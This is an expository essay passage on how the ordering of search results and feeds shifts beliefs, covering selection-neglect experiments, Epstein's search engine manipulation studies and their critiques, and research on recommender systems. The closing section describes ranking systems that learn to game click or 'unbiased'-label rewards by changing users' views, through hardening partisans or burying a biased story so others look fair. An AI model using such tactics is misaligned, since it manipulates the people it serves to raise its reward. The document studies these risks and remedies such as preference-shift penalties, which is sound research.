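| Position | Chance of opening | Favourable first | Alternating | Opposing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
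| 1 | 0.60 | for | for | against |
| 2 | 0.40 | for | against | against |
| 3 | 0.30 | for | for | against |
| 4 | 0.20 | against | against | for |
| 5 | 0.15 | against | for | for |
| 6 | 0.10 | against | against | for |
| Net doublings, $d$ | | +0.85 | +0.35 | −0.85 |
| Belief that the measure is good | | 64% | 56% | 36% |

The same six articles can therefore leave a typical reader at 64% or at 36%, depending on their order. Individual readers vary a lot. With the favourable articles first, about one reader in ten opens nothing and stays at 50%, if each decision to open an article is independent of the others. Averaging readers' final probabilities instead of their log-odds gives 63% rather than 64%.

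Alternating the two sides favors the one that goes first, though it looks fair. That side has the better place in every pair, and the small advantages add up to 0.35 of a doubling. The order for, against, against, for, against, for would look odd but is fairer, at 51%. With these probabilities, none of the twenty ways to arrange three articles on each side gives exactly 50%. To get close, an operator would also need to know how often people open the article in each position.

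Randomizing the order balances the two sides only across many readers. If the engine chose at random which side goes first in the alternating order, half its readers would end up at 56% and half at 44%. That is probably good enough for someone worried about the result of the vote, but it doesn't remove the imbalance for any individual reader.

Knowing the ranking rule helps more. A reader who opens two favourable articles at the top of the page and treats them as a fair sample goes from 50% to 80% confidence in the measure. If the reader knows that this engine puts supporters first for every measure, finding them at the top is almost no evidence about this one. A reader who also knows that there are three equally strong articles on each side can return to 50% without opening any more. But a reader who wrongly suspects such a rule will dismiss good evidence.

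The doubling rule is a simplification, because people don't always give equal weight to everything they read. Participants in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) heard from two speakers with opposite biases and gave more weight to the second piece of evidence. The same tendency in readers would reduce the advantage of the top articles among people who read the whole page, but not among those who stop after the first or second article.

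### Do people discount for selection?

Whether a selection of true information misleads readers depends on how well they correct for the way a system chose it. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues tested this on 414 students in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026), using a game much like the prosecutor's. A sender sees whether an urn is red or yellow, along with some balls drawn from it. Balls marked A make up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. The sender shows one or three balls to a receiver, who states how likely the urn is to be red. The higher this guess, the more the sender earns, whatever the urn's real colour. Senders can't fake a ball, and receivers know how many balls the sender had to choose from.

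When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, receivers put the chance of red at 82% on average, which is almost exactly right. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, they put it at 64%, which was still too high. If every sender showed the best ball, an A picked from 50 would be almost uninformative, since even the yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time. Some senders were more scrupulous and held back good balls when the urn was yellow, so an A was still slightly informative. Farina and colleagues allowed for this and estimated that receivers should have lowered their guesses by about 26 percentage points. Receivers lowered them by 17. With three balls picked from 50, they lowered their guesses by 28 points when they should have lowered them by 43, so in both cases they made roughly two-thirds of the right correction.

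Receivers saw up to three genuine balls in both versions, but they learned much less when senders had more balls to choose from. The correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess was 0.59 when senders had three balls and could show all of them, but 0.15 when they had 50 and could show three.

More disclosure helped only in part. Letting senders show three balls instead of one raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 when they had ten to choose from, but made no reliable difference when they had 50. Farina and colleagues point out that requiring senders to show as many balls as they are allowed would change almost nothing when they have many to choose from, because they already fill nearly every slot with good ones. This suggests that making a slanted results page a little longer may not fix it.

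When people correct only partially on average, everyone may be correcting a bit, or some may be correcting fully and others not at all. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found mostly the second. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them more numbers, favouring those on the side of their guess, much as a feed might favour stories that suit a user's views. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

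In one round, the first number was 150. The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110, and hid 50 and 90. Averaging the four visible numbers gave 130. Participants who remembered the two missing numbers, and knew that both must be below 100, could estimate them at about 70 each and reach the true answer of 110. The average guess was 119. A control group, who saw stand-ins for the hidden numbers on the screen, said 110.

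The average of 119 may not reflect what any individual participant believed, however. About half the participants answered consistently enough for Enke to identify the rule they followed, and 87% of these either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them altogether. Farina and colleagues likewise found that a mixture of sophisticated and naive receivers could explain the mistakes in their experiment. If readers of search results divide in the same way, a modest average effect could hide a group who take the results at face value.

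Enke's participants could mostly do the sums, but many didn't think of the missing numbers at all. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer wasn't showing roughly halved the error. Harder arithmetic increased the error, even when working out what was missing was no more difficult, presumably because people were busy with the numbers in front of them. If so, someone skimming a feed on a bus is in a poor position to consider what it leaves out.

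Other experiments found similar failures in different settings:

- Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, let senders stay silent. They disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence.
- In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) had people learn about investments from the outcomes of others. They found strong selection neglect, and it grew worse when those others were more sophisticated.
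- *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* gave senders two facts to disclose or withhold. Senders expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other, but it didn't.

It is less clear whether people learn from their mistakes. Jin and colleagues found that people lacked suspicion when they didn't get repeated feedback, which suggests that feedback might correct the problem. In Enke's experiment, six practice rounds with the right answers given afterwards made no difference. Feeds rarely provide such feedback, because readers seldom find out what they weren't shown.

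These games differ greatly from politics. The participants had no stake in the colour of an urn, and they knew the selection rule or the number of balls. Readers of a search page generally don't know such things, which should make it harder for them to correct for selection. But people are more suspicious of a partisan website than of a computer in a laboratory, and may sometimes overcorrect. The experiments support the fairly narrow conclusion that telling people a system selects what they see is not enough to make them allow for that selection.

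### When equal exposure misleads

Three articles on each side, as on the six-article page, is a fair mix only if the evidence itself is about even. Suppose nine equally good, independent studies test whether bus lanes shorten journeys, and seven find that they do while two find that they don't. By the doubling rule, someone who starts at 50% and reads all nine ends up with odds of 32 to 1, or 97%, while someone who reads a page with two studies from each side stays at 50%.

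False balance means presenting two sides as equally well supported when they aren't. Like a one-sided feed, it misleads readers who take what they can see for the whole. In one version of Enke's experiment, the computer chose the visible numbers at random, and many participants still averaged them as if the hidden ones didn't exist. Enke didn't test evenly split pages, but readers who think this way will look at two studies on each side and conclude that researchers are evenly divided.

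Showing each side in proportion to the evidence is better in principle, but somebody has to measure the evidence, and counting pages isn't enough. If the seven favourable studies all used the same data from one city, they should count roughly as one, and the reader's belief should be 33% instead of 97%. An operator who makes such judgements has a good deal of power over public opinion and may use it badly. People who distrust the operator may prefer equal space, which anyone can check by counting. But equal space favours whichever side has the weaker evidence, and it encourages people with a poor case to present the matter as a two-sided debate.

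A ballot measure usually raises questions of both fact and values. It is a factual question whether bus lanes shorten journeys. Whether the city should spend its money on buses or schools depends partly on what people care about, so studies alone can't settle it. Giving both sides equal prominence is easier to defend for the second question than for the first. A results page could give both campaigns similar places and still state above them that most of the independent studies find shorter journeys. Farina and colleagues discuss compressed formats of this kind, such as nutrition labels and credit ratings, as a way to limit selection when people have little attention to give. They add that compression loses information and that someone has to verify the summary. Both points apply equally to AI answers.

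## Measuring how far search rankings move opinion

The six-article page in the last section assumed that readers open the top results most often. They do, but this doesn't show that the order influences them. Search engines try to put the best pages first, so people who click on the top result may be choosing it for its quality. To test whether order matters, researchers have to change it without telling anyone and see whether people still click on the same pages or click on whichever pages are now at the top.

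### Why people click on the top result

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. In the first round, the students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked on the first one far more. In the second round, the researchers intercepted Google's pages before they reached the screen. Some students saw the usual order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole page reversed. Separate judges rated which results looked most relevant.

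On the swapped pages, when the first result was the more relevant of the top two, students who clicked on only one of them chose it 15 times out of 16. When the second result was more relevant, they chose it only 7 times out of 17. If relevance alone had guided them, they would have chosen the better result about equally often in either position. Relevance still had some effect, since the second result got 7 of 17 clicks when it was better and 1 of 16 when it was worse.

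Students who saw the reversed page looked further down. The average position of the results they clicked on went from 2.66 to 4.03. But according to *In Google We Trust* (Pan and colleagues, 2007), this extra scrutiny didn't make up for the worse ranking, and the students succeeded less often. None of them suspected that anyone had tampered with the results.

These experiments are small. Only 16 students in the second round produced usable eye-tracking data, and only five of those saw swapped results. The two papers also may not be independent. The Cornell Daily Sun (2007) reports that the experiment by Pan and colleagues had 22 undergraduates and ten questions, and Joachims and colleagues also recruited 22 students for their second round. A later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, found that the trust had weakened but not disappeared.

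Swapping results separates position from relevance, but it doesn't explain why position matters. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) discusses two explanations. People may take the first adequate result to save effort, or they may treat a high rank as a sign that the source is trustworthy. The second is more worrying because a high rank would then make a page more credible as well as more widely read. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, suggest that people acquire this trust by habit. About 86% of searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top. People then extend that trust to results on questions such as whether fracking is safe.

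### Five experiments with a mock search engine

A search result's position could change whether people click on it without changing what they think. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments, with 4,556 participants, on whether rankings change opinions. They called the shift in opinion they found the search engine manipulation effect. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, reprints the paper in full.

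The first three experiments each had 102 participants from the San Diego area. The researchers wanted voters without fixed opinions, so they used the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott because the participants barely knew either candidate. Participants read short biographies, rated both candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to read about the candidates on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which offered 30 real search results on five pages. Afterwards they answered the same questions.

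All participants could open the same 30 web pages. One group saw them ordered from the most favourable to Gillard to the most favourable to Abbott, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. The design is strong because only the order differed between the groups. Participants also used Kadoodle much like a real search engine, as the distribution of their clicks closely matched that found in an analysis of about 300 million real clicks, where 32.5% went to the first result and 17.6% to the second.

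In the first experiment, a quarter of the people who saw a biased ranking seemed to notice the bias. The next two experiments disguised it by moving one result for the other candidate onto the first page, in fourth place and then in third. The share who seemed to notice fell to 15% and then to zero, while votes still moved towards the favoured candidate. The third experiment was too small to be conclusive about the shift in votes, since the final votes of its three groups didn't differ significantly.

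The fourth experiment repeated the third with 2,100 people from all 50 US states, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. For the fifth, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election and gave them rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. These participants knew the candidates well and were in the middle of a noisy campaign. The fifth experiment had no neutral ranking for comparison.

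The figures for how many people noticed the bias are less reliable than the votes. To avoid suggesting bias to participants, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had bothered them, then searched their written comments for signs that they had noticed it. The researchers admit that this probably missed some people. In the fourth experiment, those who noticed the bias shifted more than those who didn't, which suggests that noticing gave people little protection. The researchers also suggest that noticing the bias made it more effective, but only 120 people noticed, and the margins of error overlap.

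### What vote manipulation power counts

The paper reports its results as "vote manipulation power", or VMP. If $x$ people in the biased groups support the favoured candidate before searching and $x'$ support that candidate afterwards, then

$$\text{VMP} = \frac{x' - x}{x}$$

Suppose 50 people in a group of 100 support a candidate before the search and 60 do afterwards. The VMP is 10/50, or 20%, although the candidate gained only ten people in 100. A rise from 10 supporters to 12 also gives a VMP of 20%, although the candidate gained only two people.

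The last column of the table shows the gain as a share of everyone who saw a biased ranking, calculated from the paper's raw counts.

| Experiment | Saw a biased ranking | Supporters before | Supporters after | VMP | Net gain per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22 |
| San Diego, light disguise | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 28 |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16 |
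| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 19 |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that vote manipulation power (VMP) adds together groups that the researchers pushed in opposite directions, which hides differences between them. In the first experiment, Gillard gained 14 supporters in the group that saw her first, while Abbott gained one in the group that saw him first. Zweig adds that the analysis largely ignores movement in the control groups, even though that movement may show that Gillard simply looked better on closer reading.

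The large American experiment holds up well against this criticism. In its control group of 700, Gillard gained 44 supporters without any help from the ranking. In the other two groups, each also of 700, Gillard gained 172 when the ranking favoured her and Abbott gained 88 when it favoured him. Correcting for the drift towards Gillard gives 128 and 132, so the ranking gained either candidate 18 or 19 supporters per 100 people. That is about half the VMP, but still a very large effect for five minutes of reading.

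Epstein and Robertson then use VMP to estimate the largest lead that a biased search engine could overturn. They multiply it by the share of voters who are online, $i$, and the share of those who are undecided, $u$:

$$W = i \times u \times \text{VMP}$$

They describe VMP here as the proportion of undecided voters whom the ranking can sway, but VMP is about twice that proportion. Zweig rejects the formula because a real manipulator would help only one candidate. However, the formula correctly gives the lead in a two-way race that starts level, where each voter who switches changes the lead by two. If ten of 100 undecided voters switch, the count goes from 50–50 to 60–40, which is a lead of 20 votes, and the VMP is also 20%.

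Vote manipulation power (VMP) is harder to interpret with three candidates. Zweig gives an example in which it reaches 110%, which can't be a share of voters. For India, Zweig prefers to say that the rankings moved between 2% and 4% of participants, depending on the candidate.

The paper's abstract nevertheless says that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more". The India experiment reaches 19.8% only after the researchers remove 56 people who had supported the favoured candidate and then switched away. They argue that a search company with detailed profiles wouldn't send biased results to people likely to react against them. But the researchers identified these people after they had reacted, and a company would have to identify them beforehand. Some people also change their answers for no particular reason. If the ranking had no effect, and 56 people happened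 to leave the favoured candidate while 56 others happened to join, removing only those who left would still produce a VMP of 8.3%.

Newspapers and Epstein have also quoted a figure of 80%. It is the VMP for moderate Republicans in the American online experiment, although Zweig traces it to India. The researchers calculated VMP for many overlapping groups, and small groups can produce extreme values by chance. In India the results ranged from 72.7% for unemployed men from Kerala to −11.8% for conservative women, among whom the candidate favoured by the rankings lost support.

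### Do other experiments find the same effect?

Epstein's group has repeated the finding several times. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) found it among 3,600 people in 39 countries, in experiments that also tested warnings about bias. Epstein and Li asked 1,137 Americans about topics other than elections, including artificial intelligence, fracking, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They excluded anyone with strong beliefs about the topic. The method was otherwise much the same, with 30 web pages on Kadoodle and a control group whose results alternated between the two sides.

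Calculated with the same formula as VMP, the number of people who held the favoured view rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for sexual orientation. These were gains of about 13, 15 and 10 people for every 100 who saw a biased ranking. Participants were much more familiar with the arguments about sexual orientation than with those in the other two debates, which may be why their opinions on it moved least. Between 29% and 50% noticed bias, because Epstein and Li had not tried to disguise it. The paper appeared in 2024, but its data are from March 2016, so they don't show how people respond to search results today.

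Epstein and Li also say that the effect "has been partially or fully replicated multiple times" and cite 15 works, eight of them by Epstein's own group. The independent ones vary a good deal. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) showed people search results that leaned towards correct or incorrect information, then asked them whether ten medical treatments worked. People who saw mostly incorrect results made more wrong decisions than people who hadn't searched at all. This is good evidence that incorrect results can mislead people about their health, but weaker evidence about the effect of ranking, because the researchers also changed what the results contained.

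*This is not what we ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) directly tested the effect of result order on five debated topics. Participants had only mild opinions and saw results that were balanced overall but differed in which side came first. Their attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to move towards the view held by most of the results they had examined. Epstein and Li include this paper in their list of replications, but its main result counts against their findings.

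The two sets of findings can be reconciled if order affects opinion mainly by changing what people read, as it did in the six-article example. Someone who opens three pages out of 30 will see a very different sample under each ranking, but someone who looks through a short, balanced list will see both sides in any order. The effect should then be large when there is a lot to read and people stop early, as in most searches. This explanation was made after the fact, though, and an experiment that varied the length of the list would test it better.

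Replications of other online experiments also suggest some caution about the exact numbers. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 Mechanical Turk experiments from 2015 to 2018 issues of *PNAS*, the journal that published Epstein and Robertson's paper. About 54% replicated, and the effects averaged 45% of their original size. These figures are a base rate for this kind of experiment. Overestimates are most common in small samples, and the original experiments averaged 292 participants, so the San Diego results should be discounted more than those from the American experiment with 2,100.

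### From the laboratory to an election

Suppose 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided. Under Epstein and Robertson's formula, a VMP of 25% would let a search engine overturn a lead of two percentage points. With the 10.6% from India, it could overturn a lead of about 0.8 points, and somewhat less in a three-way race. This could still decide a close election. But the calculation assumes that every undecided voter who is online looks up the candidates and sees the biased results, and Brookings points out that many voters don't use search engines for this. If only half did, the 0.8 points would fall to about 0.4.

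The American participants were also unusually easy to influence. They were choosing between foreign politicians in an election that was already over, so most of what they knew about the candidates came from a few articles. Even within that experiment, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew more. The Indian voters knew their candidates and had a real decision to make, and the net gain was about a fifth of the American one. Some of the difference may come from having three candidates, or from the choice of pages, which the researchers admit they made with a limited understanding of Indian politics. When a local consultant improved the rankings, VMP rose from 9.5% to 12.3%.

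It is also unclear how long the change lasts. Participants voted on a screen minutes after reading, and Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect may be temporary, since some laboratory effects on attitudes fade within hours, but they argue that a real manipulator could show people biased results for months. A more recent paper from Epstein's group, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce larger and larger shifts. During a campaign, however, voters also repeatedly see the other side's advertisements, talk to relatives and watch the news.

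Epstein and Robertson's strongest argument is that a party can answer a hostile television advertisement with one of its own, but can't buy a second dominant search engine. This is a good reason to treat search as a special case, though opponents can still reach the same voters through every other channel. The experiments excluded those channels, except in India, where the election campaign was under way and the effect was smallest.

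### Has Google changed election results?

Epstein's public claims go well beyond the experiments. He told the Senate subcommittee that Google shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016, and that it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024 if nobody monitored it. Epstein, who says he leans left, objects to any private monopoly having such power. In an article for ProMarket, he wrote that Google had probably been deciding more than 25% of the world's national elections. According to the 2015 paper, nearly 25% of national elections are won by margins under 3%. So his figure looks like an estimate of how many elections are close enough to tip, and showing that Google tipped them would take separate evidence.

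That evidence would have to show that real search results favoured one candidate. Epstein's team has tried to collect it by recording what volunteers see on their own computers. The team recruited 2,742 voters in ten swing states in 2022 and had more than 13,000 across all 50 states by December 2023. The method makes sense, because search results can differ between users and leave no public record. Deciding what counts as bias is harder because, as with the bus-lane studies, a search engine often can't both reflect the coverage and treat the two sides equally.

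Epstein also testified that, with enough monitoring, technology companies would almost certainly back down in 2024, and that if they didn't, the monitoring would prove they had rigged the election. This prediction would be difficult to prove wrong, because clean results would count as evidence that Google had been deterred.

Google denies the accusation. Amit Singhal, then head of its search team, wrote in Politico in August 2015 that the company had never re-ranked results on any topic to manipulate users' opinions. Smithsonian Magazine relayed a similar reply, that Google has an interest in keeping its results unbiased. Epstein's testimony includes screenshots from 2016 that he says show Google suppressing negative search suggestions about Clinton. Google said at the time that it removes disparaging suggestions that appear next to any person's name. Outsiders could test that explanation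 by typing in the names of other politicians. The general denials are less useful as evidence, since a company would issue them whether or not they were true.

Independent audits are more useful. Robertson, Epstein's co-author in 2015, later led one with a different team. For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), 187 people installed a browser extension that saved their results pages after Donald Trump's inauguration. The team rated each website by the politics of the registered voters who shared it on Twitter. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so Google's ranking moved the average to the right compared with the same results unranked.

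This is the opposite of what one would expect if Google were lifting left-leaning sites to the top. The selection of pages could still have been slanted, and the lean varied with the query. The ratings also describe a website's audience rather than its articles, and a newspaper with mostly Democratic readers can publish a damaging story about a Democrat. And an audit of 187 people in early 2017 can't establish what happened in 2016 or 2020. The evidence that a search engine could influence a close election is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Google has done so.

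### What users bring to the search

In all of Epstein's experiments, the researchers chose the results. On a real search engine, the user types the query first, and its wording often favours one side. Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied this in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, which reports 21 experiments on subjects such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime rates. People's existing beliefs affected the words they searched for. Someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful might type "caffeine dangers", while someone who likes coffee might type "caffeine benefits". Google returned results relevant to each query, and people changed their beliefs less than they would have after a broader search. The same thing happened with ChatGPT.

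This is almost the reverse of the search engine manipulation effect, in which a slanted list of results sways people who have no firm opinion. In this case the user's own opinion creates the slant, which then keeps that opinion in place.

Users also choose among the results they get. Robertson and colleagues (2023) compared what people saw on Google with what they clicked on during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. In both years, the news sources people chose matched their own politics more often than the sources Google showed them, and were more often unreliable. Users' own choices therefore explained more of their partisan reading than Google's ranking did. This is consistent with position bias, because a committed partisan may scroll past three newspapers to reach a favourite website while an undecided voter takes the top result.

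The operator is also partly responsible for one-sided results. Leung and Urminsky also gave people broader results for the same narrow queries, and those people changed their beliefs more. The operator decides how literally to take a query, much as Coghlan and colleagues' librarian does when a reader asks for a book. An auditor can test this by entering the same question in three wordings, one favoring each side and one neutral. If the results for "caffeine dangers" and "caffeine benefits" lean in opposite directions while those for "caffeine health effects" are a fair mixture, most of the slant came from the wording. If all three lean the same way, the auditor should check the ranking and what has been published on the subject next.

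## Checking whether a system is rewarded for changing its users

Ranking systems learn from what users do, so they can develop a slant that nobody at the company intended or knows about. If users whose views have shifted click more than other users, training can favour whatever shifts users' views. The results pages alone can't show whether a system has this incentive, so an assessor has to look at how the operator trains it.

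### A feed trained to look unbiased

In a thought experiment from AI safety research, critics accuse a company of slanting its newsfeed, and the company promises to show only unbiased stories. It lets readers label stories "biased" or "unbiased" and trains its software to show stories that get labeled "unbiased".

Readers can only label a story by how it looks to them, and many people find a story fair when it agrees with them. The software therefore learns to show each reader whatever looks unbiased to that reader. Even very crude software would do this, because the labels reward apparent fairness from the start. There would be no clumsy early lies to alert staff that the system is deceptive.

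Suppose the company then worries that its software is short-sighted, and starts rewarding it for the labels it collects over a month. The software now looks for a rule $\pi$, which picks a story for each reader on each day, that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h}\sum_{j=t}^{t+\tau} b\big(\pi(j,h);\,\theta_{h,j}\big)\right]$$

Here $b$ is how biased reader $h$ finds the story, given the reader's beliefs $\theta_{h,j}$ on day $j$, and $\tau$ is the planning horizon in days. The software minimises the total bias that all readers are expected to perceive from today, day $t$, to day $t+\tau$. If $\tau$ is zero, the software can only match stories to the beliefs readers already have. With a longer horizon, it can also lower the total by moving readers towards beliefs that make them call more stories unbiased.

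It could get there in four steps:

1. By trial and error, the software finds some readers who are easy to please, perhaps people with strong and predictable political views.
2. It detects that certain stories change readers' beliefs a lot.
3. It learns to use those stories to move particular kinds of reader towards the beliefs of the easy ones.
4. With enough data, it generalises this to all readers, using different stories for different people.

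The system might learn to place a blatantly biased story among twenty others so that the others look fair by comparison. It could use the same trick on left-wing and right-wing readers, but it would need a different biased story for each group.

The first step requires little more than a large number of readers. The third and fourth are much harder, because the software has to connect a story shown today with a label given weeks later, after the reader has seen many other things. The thought experiment therefore gives good reason to think that such a reward favours manipulation, but it doesn't show how easily a system would learn to manipulate in real training.

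### A two-step example

A feed shows a user two posts, one after the other, and earns one point per click. A moderate post gets a click with probability 0.5 each time. A polarising post gets a click with probability 0.45 at first, but seeing it shifts the user's views, and the next polarising post gets one with probability 0.8. If the system gives the second click a weight of $\gamma$, the two strategies are worth

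$$\text{moderate: } 0.5 + 0.5\gamma \qquad\qquad \text{polarising: } 0.45 + 0.8\gamma$$

A system that looks only one step ahead has $\gamma = 0$ and chooses the moderate post. The polarising strategy scores higher once $0.3\gamma$ exceeds 0.05, or when $\gamma$ is above one sixth (about 0.17). If both clicks count equally ($\gamma = 1$), the polarising strategy scores 1.25 and the moderate one scores 1.00.

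The threshold is low because the invented user is easy to shift. If the polarising post raised later clicks only to 0.52, the polarising strategy would never win in a series of two posts. It could still win in an endless series where each post counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, but only if $\gamma$ were above about 0.71. The less a single post can change a person, the further ahead a system must look before manipulation increases its reward.

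Looking only one step ahead does not fully protect the user either. Most learning systems occasionally try something at random to collect data. This one would eventually show the user a polarising post and shift their preferences, after which polarising posts would be the best choice even for a system that looks only one step ahead. A cruder system, which learned only the average click rate of each kind of post, could spread the change to everyone. If shifted users still click on moderate posts half the time, polarising posts get more clicks on average once more than one user in seven has shifted.

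### How short-sighted training can acquire a longer horizon

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system changes the data it later learns from. Software that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modelling its users better, but also by making them more predictable or driving the unpredictable ones away. This kind of shift isn't always bad, since a collision alarm that works well prevents the crashes it predicts.

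A system can have an incentive to change its users without acting on it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden if the training method wouldn't find it even with unlimited data, for instance because the method rewards each prediction separately, without counting its later effects.

Researchers built a simple game to test when software acts on a hidden incentive. In each round, the software can take half a point now, or give it up and receive a whole extra point in the next round. They trained it to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always take the half point. With ordinary training, it nearly always did. Then they added an outer loop, which trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to give up the half point scored higher, so they replaced the others. The software often ended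 up acting as if future rounds counted, although each copy was still being trained only for the current round.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site on which showing an article increases a user's interest in similar ones, and users who like what they see return more often. With the outer loop, the system became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. They built these changes into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the outer loop increased them. They also tried rotating the copies between separate environments so that no copy would benefit from its own earlier actions. This remedy worked in the game but not on the news site.

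Companies also run an outer loop when their engineers test variants of a feed on live users for some weeks and keep the one with the best metrics. Even if every variant predicts only the next click, this process can select one that does well because it changed its users. The selection is probably much weaker than in the simulations, since companies compare fewer variants and the results are noisy.

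### User tampering

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of actions. A feed trained this way is therefore directly optimized for later rewards as well as immediate ones. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) builds on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that such a feed might learn to change what its users believe.

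Their argument starts from the fact that clicks don't fully reveal a person's interests. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. The next click therefore depends on interests that the system can't observe. Recommendations can change those interests, which aff
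ects later clicks and the reward. User tampering means raising the reward by changing the user's interests in this way.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering learnable if the system can affect users' interests and would get more reward by doing so. They say a system exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations could not change users' preferences. The system in the two-step example exploits tampering when it weights both clicks equally, because it would choose moderate posts if nothing could shift the user.

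They tested this on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The software recommended 30 posts to each, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. They assumed that a partisan who sees a post from the other side becomes more likely to click on posts from their own, a simplified version of an effect that earlier research had found on social media. The software learned a three-phase strategy. With a left-wing user, it used roughly the first quarter of the posts to find out the user's politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on but which hardened their views. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and simply showed centrist posts to the centrist, whose views it couldn't shift.

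A much simpler strategy, which picked the first ten posts at random and then stuck with the most successful source, got about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because repeated training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when a safer one was available. It also suggests that an operator might be able to give up tampering without losing much reward. But neither lesson transfers easily from five invented users to a real platform, and the researchers wrote the rule that made polarisation increase the reward.

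Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, considered an operator who wants to manipulate users, and rewarded simulated systems directly for polarising or depolarising them. Sparr says the work isn't meant to show that this happens today, or even that current methods could do it.

### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

An operator could try to predict how a new ranking system will change users before launching it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this from ordinary logs of what each user saw and chose. They train a neural network to infer a user's preferences from the log and predict the next choice. They then use the network to simulate a user. The new system offers items, the network selects one, and that choice is added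 to the history for the next round. They repeat this many times to forecast how users' preferences would develop under the new system.

The forecast doesn't show which shifts are bad. Carroll and colleagues regard two sets of preferences as safe, the user's original ones and those the user would have developed with random recommendations, and they treat large departures from these as suspect. The system then earns its usual reward for engagement, plus a reward for showing items that the user would also have valued under each safe set.

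The table shows how much simulated users valued what they chose, judged by three sets of preferences. Higher is better.

| Preferences used to judge the choices | One step ahead, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current ones (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

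The long-horizon system without a penalty had the most engaged users, but what they chose had no value by their original standards. The one-step system did some of the same damage. The penalty largely prevented this damage, and Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. Engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon system, a loss few companies would call slight, but only about 8% lower than with the one-step system.

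These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained and judged the systems with the network's forecasts instead, the penalised system still did better, but the forecasts overrated the unpenalised one, giving it a total of 7.17 over the three rows when the true figure was 3.36. An operator could probably use such forecasts to compare two systems, but shouldn't rely on them to certify that a system is safe.

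All the users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which is hard to check with real people. And it penalises good changes along with bad ones. If a music service gradually introduces someone to jazz, for example, their preferences move away from both safe reference points. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead suggests a budget that limits how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, both in one step and in total. This would allow some good changes, but someone would still have to decide how large the budget should be.

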